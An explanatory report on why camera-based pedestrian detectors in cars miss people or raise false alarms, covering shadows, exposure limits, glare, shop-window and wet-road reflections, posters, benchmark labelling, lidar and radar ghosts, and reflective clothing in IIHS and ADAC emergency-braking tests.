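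There is better evidence on a related problem, detecting the shadows themselves. A black surface in the sun and a grey one in the shade can have the same luminance, so a detector cannot tell them apart by brightness. *A+D Net* (2017) describes a network trained to mark shadow pixels, and many of its false positives were dark materials. Of the shadow pixels it missed, 65% were within 10 pixels of a shadow's edge. Dark surfaces are still a problem in *Revisiting Shadow Detection from a Vision-Language Perspective* (2026), which tests methods separately on the darkest 20% of pixels in difficult images because those are the most likely to be misclassified. The method it proposes, SVL, had the fewest false positives on those pixels among the methods compared.

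This work shows that even networks trained for the task confuse dark objects with shadows. It doesn't give an error rate for pedestrian detectors, which can also use shape and surroundings. But it suggests that removing shadows before looking for people could cause errors, because the software might mistake a pedestrian's black trousers for a shadow and brighten them until they match the road.

### Exposure and deep shade

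The calculations so far assume that the camera records luminance perfectly. A real camera has an exposure setting, which controls how much light it collects for each image. Its dynamic range is the ratio between the highest and lowest luminance it can record in one exposure. On a sunny day, a white shirt in the sun can be nearly 2,000 times as bright as a dark coat under a bridge.

An ordinary image stores each colour of each pixel as a whole-number level from 0 to 255. Suppose the camera sets its exposure so that a perfectly white surface in full sun gets level 255. The table shows the levels for a dark coat (reflectance 0.05) and asphalt (reflectance 0.1) in the same light. In linear storage, the level is proportional to luminance. Most cameras instead apply a curve that gives more levels to dark areas. The last column uses a common curve, in which the level is proportional to luminance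 to the power 1/2.2.

| Light on both surfaces | Coat and asphalt, linear | Coat and asphalt, with curve |
|---|---|---|
| Full sun | 13 and 26 | 65 and 90 |
| One fifth of full sun | 3 and 5 | 31 and 43 |
| One hundredth of full sun | 0 and 0 | 8 and 11 |

The asphalt is twice as bright as the coat in every row, but in the deepest shade only three levels separate them, even with the curve. Sensor noise or image compression can easily hide a difference that small. Giving these shaded surfaces the levels they have in full sun would take an exposure 100 times as long. Everything in the sun with a reflectance above 0.01 would then reach level 255, including the road and anyone standing on it.

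### The Frankfurt study of 21 factors

The broadest test of lighting is in *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors* (Smajić, 2022), a master's thesis written at Goethe University Frankfurt in cooperation with Volkswagen. Smajić examined 21 features of a person or scene that might make detection harder and kept 16 as "performance limiting factors".

Smajić trained six common detectors on 56,161 computer-generated street images and tested them on another 145,518. The simulator recorded the sun's position, the clouds and other conditions for every image. He then trained five of the detectors further on CityPersons and tested them on 500 of its real photographs. Each detector ran at the confidence threshold that had worked best on a separate set of images.

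He counted only misses that mattered most for safety, leaving out people more than 50 m away and people largely overlapped by someone closer. A box needed an IoU of only 0.25 to match. Even so, the detector that found the most people in the real photographs still missed about a fifth of them.

Smajić measured recall, the share of people the detector found, for features of a person, such as brightness. He used the F1 score for features of a whole scene, such as cloud cover. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. The table shows the results related to light.

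| Factor | Computer-generated images | CityPersons photographs | Retained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of edges along the person's outline | 50% drop for the weakest edges | 50% drop for the weakest edges | Yes |
| Variety of grey values in the box (entropy) | Recall falls to zero at the lowest values | Recall falls with entropy | Yes |
| Brightness of the person | Over 30% drop for very bright people | No clear effect | Yes |
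| Sun position | 10% drop in low sun | Not recorded | Yes |
| Sky | Clear sky worst, partly cloudy about 5% better | Not recorded | Yes |
| Contrast of the whole image | No clear effect | No clear effect | No |
| Brightness of the whole image | No clear effect | No clear effect | No |
| Lens flare | Too few images to tell | Not recorded | No |

The result for outlines fits the coat example best. Smajić measured how sharply brightness changes in a thin band around each person, and the detectors missed far more people when the change was weak. A lack of training examples can't explain this, because weak outlines were common in both training sets. But distant or blurred people also have weak outlines, and he analyzed each factor separately, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of weak outlines. Recall also fell, by more than 30% in CityPersons, when the background inside the box had very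 few edges. Some of these people were therefore probably in blurred or featureless parts of the image rather than blending into the road.

Entropy is low when most pixels in a box share a few grey values, as they would in deep shade. A box with four equally common grey levels has an entropy of 2 bits, and one with 64 has 6 bits. But the collapse at the lowest values is weak evidence, because few training examples had such low entropy.

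The detectors had the most trouble with very bright people in the computer-generated images, and brightness made no clear difference in the photographs. These results do not support the idea that people in the shade are generally harder to find. They are consistent with the luminance calculation, in which a person's contrast depends on the light behind them as well as the light on them.

Low sun and clear skies both produce strong shadows, and detection was worse in both. Clear skies were common in the training images, so a lack of examples probably doesn't explain the worse results there. But neither result isolates the effect of shadows, because low-sun images were also darker and more orange, and Smajić suspected that the effect of the sky came from other factors that vary with it.

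Smajić also rejected a factor called "contrast to background", but this doesn't count against the coat example, because his measure compares how much the grey values vary within the person with how much they vary within the background. It would be zero both for a plain white coat on a plain black road and for a grey coat on a road of exactly the same grey, so it can't show whether equal brightness hides people. Zhang and colleagues had also found no link between low contrast and low scores, but only for one older detector.

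The total of 16 factors deserves less weight than the individual results, because Smajić judged each factor by looking at graphs, without a statistical test. He also applied his rule unevenly, keeping box shape as a factor even though he thought a lack of training examples partly explained its effect.

### Sun glare, fog and dust

When the sun shines into a lens, scattered light adds a veil of brightness V to part of the image. Fog and dust also add light, but they block some of the light from the person as well. If t is the share that gets through and A is the brightness of the fog itself, then

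glare: L′ = L + V

fog: L′ = t × L + (1 − t) × A

The light grey coat and the asphalt, now both in full sun, have luminances of 0.5 and 0.1. A veil of glare that adds 0.4 raises them to 0.9 and 0.5. The contrast falls from 4 to 0.8, but the difference between them is still 0.4. In fog that lets through a tenth of the light, the difference shrinks to 0.04, and it shrinks further as the person gets farther away. Software can in principle subtract a smooth veil of glare, unless the pixels have reached their maximum level and lost the detail.

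*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) distinguishes direct glare, in which a low sun shines straight into the camera, from indirect glare, in which an overexposed patch hides lane lines or other road markings. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) proposes a filter that accounts for pixels at their maximum level, and reports better results in object detection and four other driving tasks.

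Training on images with glare can also help. *GLARE* (2022) is a set of traffic-sign images taken in sun glare. Detectors trained on LISA, a dataset without sun glare, did very badly on these images, while detectors trained on glare images did much better. This suggests that some of the errors came from a lack of examples rather than from lost detail. People vary much more in shape than traffic signs do, so pedestrian detectors may improve less.

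### Results on dark roads

*Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, describes a study of nearly 1,500 crashes involving cars from model years 2017 to 2020. Jessica Cicchino compared identical models with and without AEB for pedestrians, and accounted for differences in headlights and drivers. Cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries.

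For nearly 650 of the crashes, Cicchino had details of the lighting and the speed limit:

| Condition | Reduction in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial lighting | 33% |
| Night, without lighting | No difference |
| Speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less | 32% |
| Speed limit of 30–35 mph (48–56 km/h) | 34% |
| Speed limit of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more | No reduction |

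Three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the US happen at night, so the lack of benefit on unlit roads matters a great deal. Speed may contribute to it as well as darkness, because unlit roads often have high speed limits and a fast car needs to detect people from much farther away. Distant pedestrians are also harder to see by headlight. The light weakens roughly with the square of the distance, so a pedestrian 60 m away gets about a ninth of the light that reaches one 20 m away.

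Track tests can separate the effect of darkness from that of speed. IIHS tested eight small SUVs in full darkness, with high beams and then with low beams. Excluding one that used only radar, the SUVs generally fell from "superior", the top rating in the daytime test, to "advanced" with high beams and "basic" with low beams. Only the light had changed, so the drop most likely came from perception.

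Better headlights did not reliably lead to better results. The two worst performers with low beams, the Honda CR-V and Volvo XC40, both had headlights rated good. With low beams, the Toyota C-HR did better than every other car, even when fitted with headlights rated poor. These cars are several years old, and IIHS noted that some of the better systems were too new to appear in its crash study.

### The Tesla investigation

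NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimates that the inquiry into crashes of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility involved about 2.4 million cars when it opened. The next stage, an engineering analysis, began on 18 March 2026, according to a second NHTSA notice with the same title (2026). This is often the last stage before a recall, and according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, it covers 3.2 million cars.

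NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and Just Auto reports that the agency is examining six more. Tesla has since updated the software that is meant to recognise when the cameras' view is poor. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Jalopnik reports that NHTSA also believes Tesla may have under-reported crashes because of limits in its data.

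The fatal crash happened on an Arizona highway in November 2023. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026) that Johna Story, 71, had got out of her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident linked to sun glare, when a Model Y using FSD hit her. Her family settled with Tesla in June 2026 on undisclosed terms.

NHTSA's July 2026 request for information had 24 items and a deadline of 12 August, according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), an article in another Chinese outlet, 快科技, that relays a report by the news site Electrek. NHTSA asked for records connected to an internal Tesla document about radar, and for records about a 2024 change that made the poor-visibility warning yellow instead of red and removed its sound. As of early October 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have ordered a recall or closed its inquiry.

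These crashes show that a camera-based system can fail in ordinary traffic when visibility is poor. They don't provide a rate for sun glare, because the published summaries don't separate the nine crashes into those involving glare and those involving fog or dust. They are also little evidence about shadows, which don't obscure the camera's view.

### What other sensors can fix

A high-dynamic-range (HDR) camera combines long and short exposures, or uses pixels with different sensitivities, to record detail in both sun and deep shade. With 65,536 linear levels instead of 256, the dark coat and the asphalt, lit by a hundredth of full sunlight, would be recorded at levels 33 and 66 instead of both at 0. Some of this added detail can be lost if software compresses the image to 256 levels before the detector uses it. Objects that move between exposures may also have blurred or doubled edges.

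HDR doesn't help distinguish the light coat in the shade from the sunlit asphalt, because both have the same luminance and so get the same pixel value at every exposure. An HDR camera also records shadow edges and human-shaped shadows at least as clearly as an ordinary camera.

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects give off because of their temperature. They work without visible light, and a warm person usually stands out from a cool road whatever the colour of their coat. A moving person's shadow barely shows, because the ground has little time to cool. But on a hot day the road can be as warm as a person's clothes, and the thermal contrast then disappears. Thick coats hide body heat, and ordinary glass blocks the wavelengths these cameras use, so carmakers cannot mount one behind a normal windscreen. The detector also has to be trained on thermal images, and gaps in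 that training data can cause the same kinds of errors as gaps in visible-light data.

Radar doesn't depend on visible light. In the IIHS track tests, the radar-only Volkswagen Taos performed about the same in the dark as in daylight, but it had the worst daytime result of the eight cars. The two best cars at night, the C-HR and the Ford Bronco Sport, combined a camera with radar. Three others with the same combination did no better than the two cars that had only cameras.

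## Why are reflections and pictures of people detected as pedestrians?

A shadow shows at most a person's outline. A reflection in a shop window also shows the face, clothes and walk, and a poster shows all of these except the walk. Because reflections and posters look so much like people, a detector can give both a high score. Detecting a reflection as a pedestrian is wrong only about location, since the person is real but standing somewhere else. *Vulnerable road user detection* (Mannion, 2019), a survey, lists reflections, clothes in shop windows and large advertisements that show people as causes of false alarms.

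### The geometry of a shop window

A flat mirror forms a life-size, upright image of a person, as far behind the glass as the person stands in front of it. Suppose a glass shopfront is 6 m to the right of a passing car's camera. A pedestrian 1.8 m tall stands on the pavement 20 m ahead, 2 m from the glass. The reflection appears to stand inside the shop, 2 m behind the glass and also 20 m ahead.

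With the camera from the shadow examples (1.3 m above the road, focal length 1,000 pixels), the pedestrian appears 200 pixels right of the image centre and the reflection appears 400 pixels right of it. Both are 90 pixels tall, with feet 65 pixels below the horizon. To show the whole body, the glass only needs to extend from 33 cm to 1.68 m above the pavement.

A detector can't use the left-right swap in a mirror to identify a reflection, because people look much the same either way round and engineers often flip training images to get more examples. Searching for two identical figures doesn't work either, because the glass shows this pedestrian from an angle about 33 degrees different from the camera's direct view, and in other positions the real person may be outside the picture.

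The reflection also moves like a person. If the pedestrian walks away from the road towards the shop, the reflection appears to walk out of the shop towards the road. Software that forecasts paths could then wrongly predict that someone will step off the kerb.

A single pane reflects about 8% of the light that hits it straight on, and about a quarter at the shallow angle in this example, so the reflection stands out when the street is bright and the shop is dark. After dark, light from a lit shop hides the reflection, but the camera can then clearly see the mannequins and clothes inside.

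Measuring depth with two cameras doesn't expose the error. A stereo system compares where an object appears in the left and right images, and the difference in pixels is

disparity = focal length × distance between cameras / distance to object

If the cameras are 20 cm apart, an object 20 m ahead has a disparity of 10 pixels. A sticker on the glass where the reflection appears, 15 m ahead, would have a disparity of 13.3 pixels. Light from the reflection reaches both cameras as if it came from a person 20 m ahead, so the system measures 10 pixels and reports a person of normal height at a believable distance.

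### Posters, clothes and mannequins

A poster is easier to identify with stereo than a reflection, because it is flat and its apparent depth is its real depth. Flatness is hard to measure from far away, though. At 20 m, the 30 cm between the front and back of a body changes the disparity by only about 0.15 pixels. The distance between a person and the background is a better clue. At the same range, the disparity of a pedestrian 2 m in front of a wall differs from the wall's by nearly a pixel, while a poster on the wall has the same disparity as the wall. Stereo can also be used to measure the real size of a figure in a large advertisement. A figure 3.6 m tall and 40 m away covers 90 pixels, the same as a 1.8 m pedestrian 20 m away, but has half the disparity.

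Clothes on a rail or a dummy have real depth as well as the right texture. A mannequin also has the full shape of a person, so data from a sensor that measures shape will reinforce the detector's mistake. Its stillness doesn't distinguish it from a pedestrian either, because many pedestrians stand still while waiting to cross.

It isn't clear that a car should reject every mannequin. Track tests of automatic emergency braking use dummies, so a detector that reliably rejected them would fail those tests. A mannequin in a shop window matters little for driving because of where it is.

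### Wet roads

A wet road forms an upside-down image directly below a person's feet. If the water is smooth and covers enough of the road, the image is as tall in pixels as the person. Suppose a pedestrian is 100 pixels tall and the detector's box includes the whole reflection, slightly lengthened by ripples, so that it is 210 pixels tall and just as wide. The correct box lies entirely inside it:

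IoU = 100 / 210 ≈ 0.48

The overlap is just too low for a match, as with a box widened by a shadow, so a person in plain view counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

A puddle rarely has this effect. To reflect all of the pedestrian 20 m away, the water would have to reach from their feet to a point 8.4 m from the camera. If only the last 3 m before their feet are wet, the reflection shows the lowest 23 cm of their legs, which adds about 11 pixels to a 90-pixel box. Long reflections need a long stretch of wet road, which is common in heavy rain but missing from many datasets. *EuroCity Persons* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2019) lists four other road benchmarks, including Caltech and CityPersons, as having only dry weather.

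To measure the effect of reflections, *Impact of Surface Reflections in Maritime Obstacle Detection* (2024) used software to paint them out of images, then ran the same detectors on both versions. It compared the numbers of correct and false detections and how tightly the boxes fitted. Comparing images with reflections to a separate set without them would have been less reliable, because the two sets could differ in other ways. The same test would work for wet streets if the painting left no marks that might affect the detector.

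### False alarms in EuroCity Persons

The best evidence for detectors in cars comes from the failure analysis that Braun and colleagues first published in 2018. Their annotators had marked depictions, such as large posters, and reflections, such as those in shop windows, as a separate class, so the researchers could count how often the detector detected one as a pedestrian.

Braun and colleagues name clothes, depictions and reflections as main sources of confusion with real pedestrians. They analysed a version of Faster R-CNN trained on people of all sizes, including heavily hidden ones, which had a log-average miss rate (LAMR) of 8.1% on the "reasonable" subset. They looked at examples of its errors at 0.3 false positives per image, which would come to about 3,600 false alarms over roughly 12,000 daytime test images.

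The researchers also varied the threshold, taking the detector from 6 false alarms per image down to 0.004, and sorted the false alarms automatically at each setting. Boxes that touched a labelled person or an ignore region made up about 60% of false alarms at the loosest setting and about 40% at the strictest. The share that fell on depictions and reflections grew as the threshold became stricter. Raising the threshold removes some of these, but it removes other kinds of false alarm faster, because reflections and posters often score as high as real people.

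At 0.3 false alarms per image, about three-quarters of the false alarms were under 80 pixels tall, which is the height of a person about 31 m away with this camera. But clothes, depictions of people and reflections also caused larger, high-scoring false alarms, which leave a car less time to wait for a better view.

Some of the supposed false alarms were real people. When the researchers checked the detector's output at the same setting, they found 230 people taller than 32 pixels whom the annotators had missed. That is about 0.5% of the roughly 48,000 pedestrians in the test set, but would be about 6% of the 3,600 false alarms.

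The detector is now old, and the best daytime entry on the benchmark has about half its LAMR. That average can't show whether reflections are among the remaining errors. *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* (2025) covers newer ways to reduce false alarms in detectors that, like Faster R-CNN, first propose regions and then classify them. Some give the network richer features of people, and others add data from more sensors. Recent tests that count reflections, posters and mannequins separately are hard to find, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains.

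### Whether to count them as errors

A benchmark can count a box on a poster as a false alarm or ignore it. EuroCity Persons counts it as a false alarm. Braun and colleagues call this policy strict and say they chose it with the application in mind, but they note that their separate labels would make it easy to ignore these boxes instead.

Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, publishes a dataset for researchers. Its labelling rules, as *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) and *CorrMem* (2026) reprint them, tell annotators not to label "mannequins, statues, billboards, posters, or reflections of people". Under the usual scoring, a box on one of these is therefore a false alarm. The rules also exclude any object that annotators can't identify as a pedestrian from the camera image, so a box on a real but indistinct person counts as a false alarm too.

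Other datasets are more lenient. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for tracking people in video, lists reflections, drawings, photographs, dolls and mannequins as distractors, and its scoring doesn't penalise systems for detecting or missing ambiguous cases. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* describes a road dataset whose annotators mark printed images of people and statues as "ignore".

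*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) includes an example specification that defines a pedestrian as "any live person on foot". This definition excludes posters and mannequins, but annotators could still disagree about whether it covers the reflection of a live person.

The choice affects published scores even when the detector stays the same. In the earlier example with ten images, one of the three false alarms was a box on a poster. Ignoring that box lowers the FPPI from 0.3 to 0.2, while the miss rate stays at 20%.

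LAMR can change too, because it averages miss rates at fixed false-positive rates. Suppose a detector run on 1,000 images at a strict threshold produces 10 false alarms, 4 of them on posters and reflections. That is 0.01 false positives per image, and at this rate the detector misses 30% of pedestrians. If the benchmark ignores those 4 false alarms, the threshold can be lowered until 4 others appear, and the miss rate at 0.01 false positives per image might fall to 26%. The effect is likely to be largest at the strict end of the curve, where reflections and depictions make up more of the errors.

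Braun and colleagues give no overall score under the lenient policy, but they measured the effect of a similar choice for cyclists and other riders. Their baseline detector had a LAMR of 9.4% when the benchmark ignored pedestrian boxes on riders, and 11.0% when it counted them as errors. A difference of 1.6 points could easily change how two detectors rank.

Ignoring detections of people on posters in a test is reasonable if later software reliably removes them, but less suitable for a car that brakes on the detector's output alone. Where posters are labelled, reporting scores with and without these detections would take little extra work.

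### Labels as a remedy

How posters are labelled also affects what a detector learns. Unlabelled posters count as background, so the detector learns to reject them. If posters are labelled as ignore regions and the training software skips those regions, the detector is not trained to reject them.

Labelling them as people would be worse. To test the effect of such mistakes, Braun and colleagues took 11,000 high-scoring false alarms from a partly trained detector, labelled them as pedestrians and trained Faster R-CNN on the result. Its LAMR rose from 9.4% to 12.7%. Adding nearly twice as many false labels at random places made no difference, so the harm came from labelling things that resemble people.

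The researchers suggest training the detector to recognise reflections and depictions as separate classes. They did not test this, but adding a class for riders lowered the pedestrian LAMR from 11.0% to 10.3% under the strict scoring. Unlike a rider, though, a reflection can look exactly like a pedestrian, so the network would have to use the window frame, the faint overlay of the shop interior or other parts of the scene to tell them apart. A detector that learns to reject people surrounded by glass might also reject someone waiting in a glass bus shelter, and the benchmark might not show it, because EuroCity Persons ignores people behind glass in its scoring.

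Another approach is to have the network estimate how uncertain its predictions are. Mannion shows an example in which the estimated uncertainty is higher on difficult surfaces such as vehicle windows. In 2019 the method was too slow for a car's computer.

### Checking size and position

A car can also check whether a detected person would fit into the scene. Braun and colleagues recommend rejecting boxes that are not on the ground or imply an impossible height. On a flat road, the software can calculate both from the box:

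distance = focal length × camera height / pixels from the horizon down to the bottom of the box

person's height = distance × box height in pixels / focal length

The table applies these formulas with the same camera as before.

| What is in the box | Box height, pixels | Bottom edge below horizon, pixels | Calculated distance | Calculated height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 20 m away | 90 | 65 | 20 m | 1.8 m |
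| Reflection in the shop window | 90 | 65 | 20 m | 1.8 m |
| Billboard figure 3.6 m tall, 40 m away and 1 m above the ground | 90 | 7.5 | 173 m | 15.6 m |
| Poster figure 1.3 m tall, 20 m away and 40 cm above the ground | 65 | 45 | 29 m | 1.9 m |
| Upside-down reflection on a wet road | 90 | 155 | 8.4 m | 0.75 m |
| Pedestrian and wet-road reflection together | 180 | 155 | 8.4 m | 1.5 m |
| Pedestrian 20 m away, while the car's nose dips by 1 degree | 90 | 48 | 27 m | 2.5 m |

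The check easily rejects the billboard, and probably the upside-down reflection. It accepts the small poster, which has the right size for a person farther away.

A check that estimates a person's height from where the detection box meets the ground can't reject a reflection in a shop window. A vertical mirror reflects level ground onto the same level, so the reflected feet appear exactly where real feet would be. The check also accepts a box stretched to cover both a person and their reflection on a wet road, because the lower bottom edge makes the person seem closer, which nearly cancels the box's extra height. The software then places a 1.5 m person at less than half the real person's distance, and the car might brake too early.

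In the last row, the check causes a miss. If the software doesn't correct for the dip of the car's nose, a real pedestrian appears to be 2.5 m tall, and a strict height limit would delete the detection. A looser limit avoids this but lets more posters through. Slopes cause similar errors.

### Tracking over several images

Many false alarms come from objects at different distances that happen to line up in a human shape, such as a post in front of a dark doorway. As the car moves, the objects separate and the shape disappears. Braun and colleagues cite an earlier study in which tracking removed up to 37% of false positives. Mannion expects tracking to help with reflections too, since a reflection in one image may be missing from the next.

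That is true of a brief glint on a car door, but a flat window can show a reflection for much longer. In the shopfront example, the point on the glass where the reflection appears moves forward by only 25 cm for every metre the car drives, so a pane 2 m wide could show the reflection for 8 m of driving. At 30 km/h and 20 images a second, that is nearly a second, or about 19 images in a row. During that time, the reflection moves through the picture exactly as a real person inside the shop would. A poster stays consistent for even longer. Requiring several matching detections before the car reacts will therefore remove few of these errors.

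### False objects in lidar and radar

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. It works well against posters because it detects a flat surface with nobody in front of it. Braun and colleagues point out that production cars often combine the camera with lidar, radar or a second camera, so a false detection from the camera alone need not trigger the brakes.

Reflections in glass are harder to rule out with lidar. A laser pulse can pass through a window and hit something inside, but it can also bounce off the glass, hit the pedestrian on the pavement and return the same way. The lidar calculates position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it places the pedestrian behind the glass, where the reflection appears in the camera image. In the shopfront example, the real person is 20.4 m from the sensor and the false one 21.5 m. Ordinary glass weakens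 the false return because the pulse bounces off it twice. If the pane reflects a quarter of the light each time, about 6% remains. A metal-coated office front reflects much more.

Lidar data can contain clues to such errors. Waymo's dataset description, *Perception*, says the data include the two strongest returns of each pulse and how much each return is stretched in time. A long stretch can mean something smeared or refracted the laser light. If one return comes from a window and the other from beyond it, software can infer the more distant object is behind glass. But clean glass at a shallow angle sends little light straight back, so the window may be missing from the data.

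Wet roads can also deflect the pulses forwards, so part of the road surface disappears from the lidar data. Some deflected pulses may then hit a person, producing points that appear below the road. Software can safely discard these points if it knows the height of the ground.

Most car radars use radio waves about 4 mm long. Many surfaces that look dull to a camera are smooth at that scale, so guard rails, parked vans and some walls act as mirrors. The signal can also return by a different route. If the shopfront reflects radio waves well, a signal that travels directly to the pedestrian and returns via the shopfront gives a distance of 21.0 m, halfway between the distances to the real person and the mirror image. If the pedestrian walks, these false objects move too, so a filter that keeps only moving objects won't remove them.

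Combining sensors works best when they make different mistakes. For example, a poster causes a false detection with a camera but not with a lidar. A strongly reflective building front can cause false detections with a camera, a lidar and a radar at nearly the same place, and their agreement then makes the false pedestrian look more certain. Requiring agreement can also lead the car to miss real pedestrians, because people reflect radio waves much more weakly than cars do. If the radar doesn't register a pedestrian beside a parked van, the car may reject a correct camera detection.

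### Maps of buildings

A map can supply the wall's position, which the other checks lack. In the shopfront example, the reflection appears 2 m inside the building, so software with an accurate map and a good distance estimate could reject it. This is much harder if the pedestrian stands 30 cm from the glass, because the reflection then appears only 30 cm behind it, and a small error in the map or the car's estimated position hides the difference. Maps also leave out passing buses, which can have reflections in their windows and pictures of people in the advertisements on their sides.

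This rule works least well at doorways. A person leaving a shop is inside the mapped building until the last step, so deleting every detection behind the wall would delay the car's response to them. It is safer to keep tracking these detections but brake only once they cross the building line.

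## Why can reflective clothing hide a pedestrian from a car?

Reflections in shop windows mostly cause false alarms, but reflective clothing, which people wear to be seen, can make a car miss a real pedestrian. In track tests published in 2025 and 2026, several cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) braked for a dummy in dark clothes but hit it when it wore reflective strips.

### How reflective clothing works

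Matt cloth scatters the light from a headlight in all directions, so little returns to the car. Retroreflective material sends most of the light back towards its source. DGUV, the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that tiny prisms or mirrored beads in the fabric produce this effect. Safety workwear combines retroreflective strips for the dark with fluorescent cloth, usually yellow or orange, for daylight.

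The returning light spreads out slightly, enough to reach the driver's eyes and a camera behind the windscreen. If the camera is 70 cm above the headlights and the pedestrian is 40 m away, the camera is only 1 degree off the returning beam. Street lamps add little to the strips' brightness as seen from the car, because the strips send that light back towards the lamps.

Reflectors help human drivers see pedestrians from much farther away. Dagens PS's *Livsfara*, a Swedish news article, gives figures from the insurer Folksam. With low beams, a driver can see a pedestrian with a good reflector from up to 125 m away, but a pedestrian in dark clothes only from 20 to 30 m. A car at 50 km/h covers the longer distance in 9 seconds and the shorter one in about 2.

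A driver also has to recognise the bright object as a person, and this depends on where the reflectors are. People can recognise someone walking from a few moving points of light, which psychologists call biological motion perception. Strips on the wrists, elbows, knees and ankles swing in a pattern that only a walking body makes. BFU, the Swiss accident-prevention organisation, considers reflectors especially effective on the wrists and ankles.

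A detector that processes one image at a time can't use this movement. With the camera from the earlier examples, a strip 3 cm wide covers only 1.5 pixels at 20 m, so a single image shows scattered short bright lines. Tracking software could in principle follow their movement, but it usually works only with boxes that the detector has already accepted.

### The IIHS study

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three small SUVs for IIHS, the US research institute behind the earlier tests in darkness. They drove a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all from model year 2023, at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a pedestrian crossing. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

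- a black sweatshirt and trousers
- black trousers and a retroreflective running jacket
- black clothes with 3 cm retroreflective strips on the limbs and major joints
- a white sweatshirt and trousers

Kidd and Spivey tested every outfit with the car's low beams and three levels of road lighting: none, 10 lux and 20 lux. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux at crossings. The dummy crossed from either the near or the far side of the road. This made 24 combinations for each car, and the researchers added two with high beams, black clothes and no road lighting. They ran each combination up to three times, but ended early if the car had clearly failed to respond or had come to a complete or near stop twice in a row.

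The cars hit the dummy in 59% of the 167 runs. The Honda hit it in 84% of its 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of its 59, and the Subaru in one of its 53 (2%).

The table shows how much the Honda and the Mazda slowed on average with low beams. The figures come from *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), IIHS's summary of the study. An average below 100% means the car hit the dummy in at least one run.

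| Car | Road lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed when the dummy wore the reflective strips. The clearest comparison comes from the Mazda's runs at 20 lux. It slowed by 84% when the dummy wore plain black clothes, but didn't slow after the researchers added strips to them. The car, speed, path and lighting were the same, so the strips probably caused a fault in perception. The Honda's runs without road lighting can't show the effect of the strips, because the car didn't slow for any outfit under those conditions.

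The Honda never slowed for the reflective jacket, even on a lit crossing. The Mazda slowed more for the jacket than for black clothes in the two darker conditions, but less at 20 lux.

The Subaru stopped in time in every run except one, which used the strips and 10 lux of lighting and ended in a collision. IIHS says the car slowed by more than 80% in that run, but its own table gives 82% as the average for that outfit and lighting. Because the car stopped completely in the other runs, it probably slowed by much less than 80% in this one.

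Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The Honda slowed by 95% for white clothes at 10 lux but only by 62% at 20 lux, and it is hard to see why more light would make white clothes harder to detect. With at most three runs from each side of the road, one bad run can change an average a lot. Kidd and Spivey did no statistical tests, and they tested only three models at one speed. The 0% results for the strips are more convincing because they occurred in two cars at every lighting level.

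The study differs most from real roads in the black clothing worn under the strips. Road workers usually wear strips on bright orange or yellow cloth. Kidd and Spivey thought this cloth might keep the body's shape recognisable, but they left the question to future research.

### The ADAC test

ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, tested real workwear in a study published in October 2026. The German trade publication SAZ Aktuell carries the club's press release. ADAC used a Mercedes CLA, a Tesla Model Y, a BYD Seal, a Hyundai Tucson, a Dacia Duster and an Opel Astra, and based the procedure on the night tests of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe.

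The testers first ran each car at night towards an adult and a child dummy without reflective clothing. They looked for the highest speed at which the car still avoided a collision, and used it as that car's reference speed for the scenario. They then changed the dummy's clothes:

- All six cars avoided the adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest.
- Nearly all of them detected the adult in standard workwear much too late or not at all. Construction workers, ambulance crews and police officers wear clothing of this kind.
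- All six detected the child in dark clothes, but nearly all failed when the child wore reflective clothing and carried a school bag.

The Mercedes was the only car to detect the child in reflective clothing running into the road from behind a parked car. But according to the Austrian newspaper Heute, it warned too late or braked only partially for the adult in workwear and couldn't entirely prevent a collision.

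ADAC's choice of reference speeds makes the test very sensitive. At the highest speed from which a car can still stop, even a short delay causes a collision. If the car brakes at a constant rate a and reacts late by a time t, it hits the dummy at

impact speed = √(2 × a × v × t)

where v is the speed before braking. For a car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² and reacts 0.3 seconds late, this gives 29 km/h. A collision in this test is therefore compatible with a detector that found the dummy slightly late and would have stopped the car from a lower speed. The same sensitivity makes the good result for the ordinary vest more impressive, since it can hardly have delayed the cars at all.

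The reference speeds differed, so ADAC warns against ranking the cars by their results. The press release doesn't give the speeds or the number of runs, so the size of the delays is unknown. Heute reports that some cars didn't brake at all.

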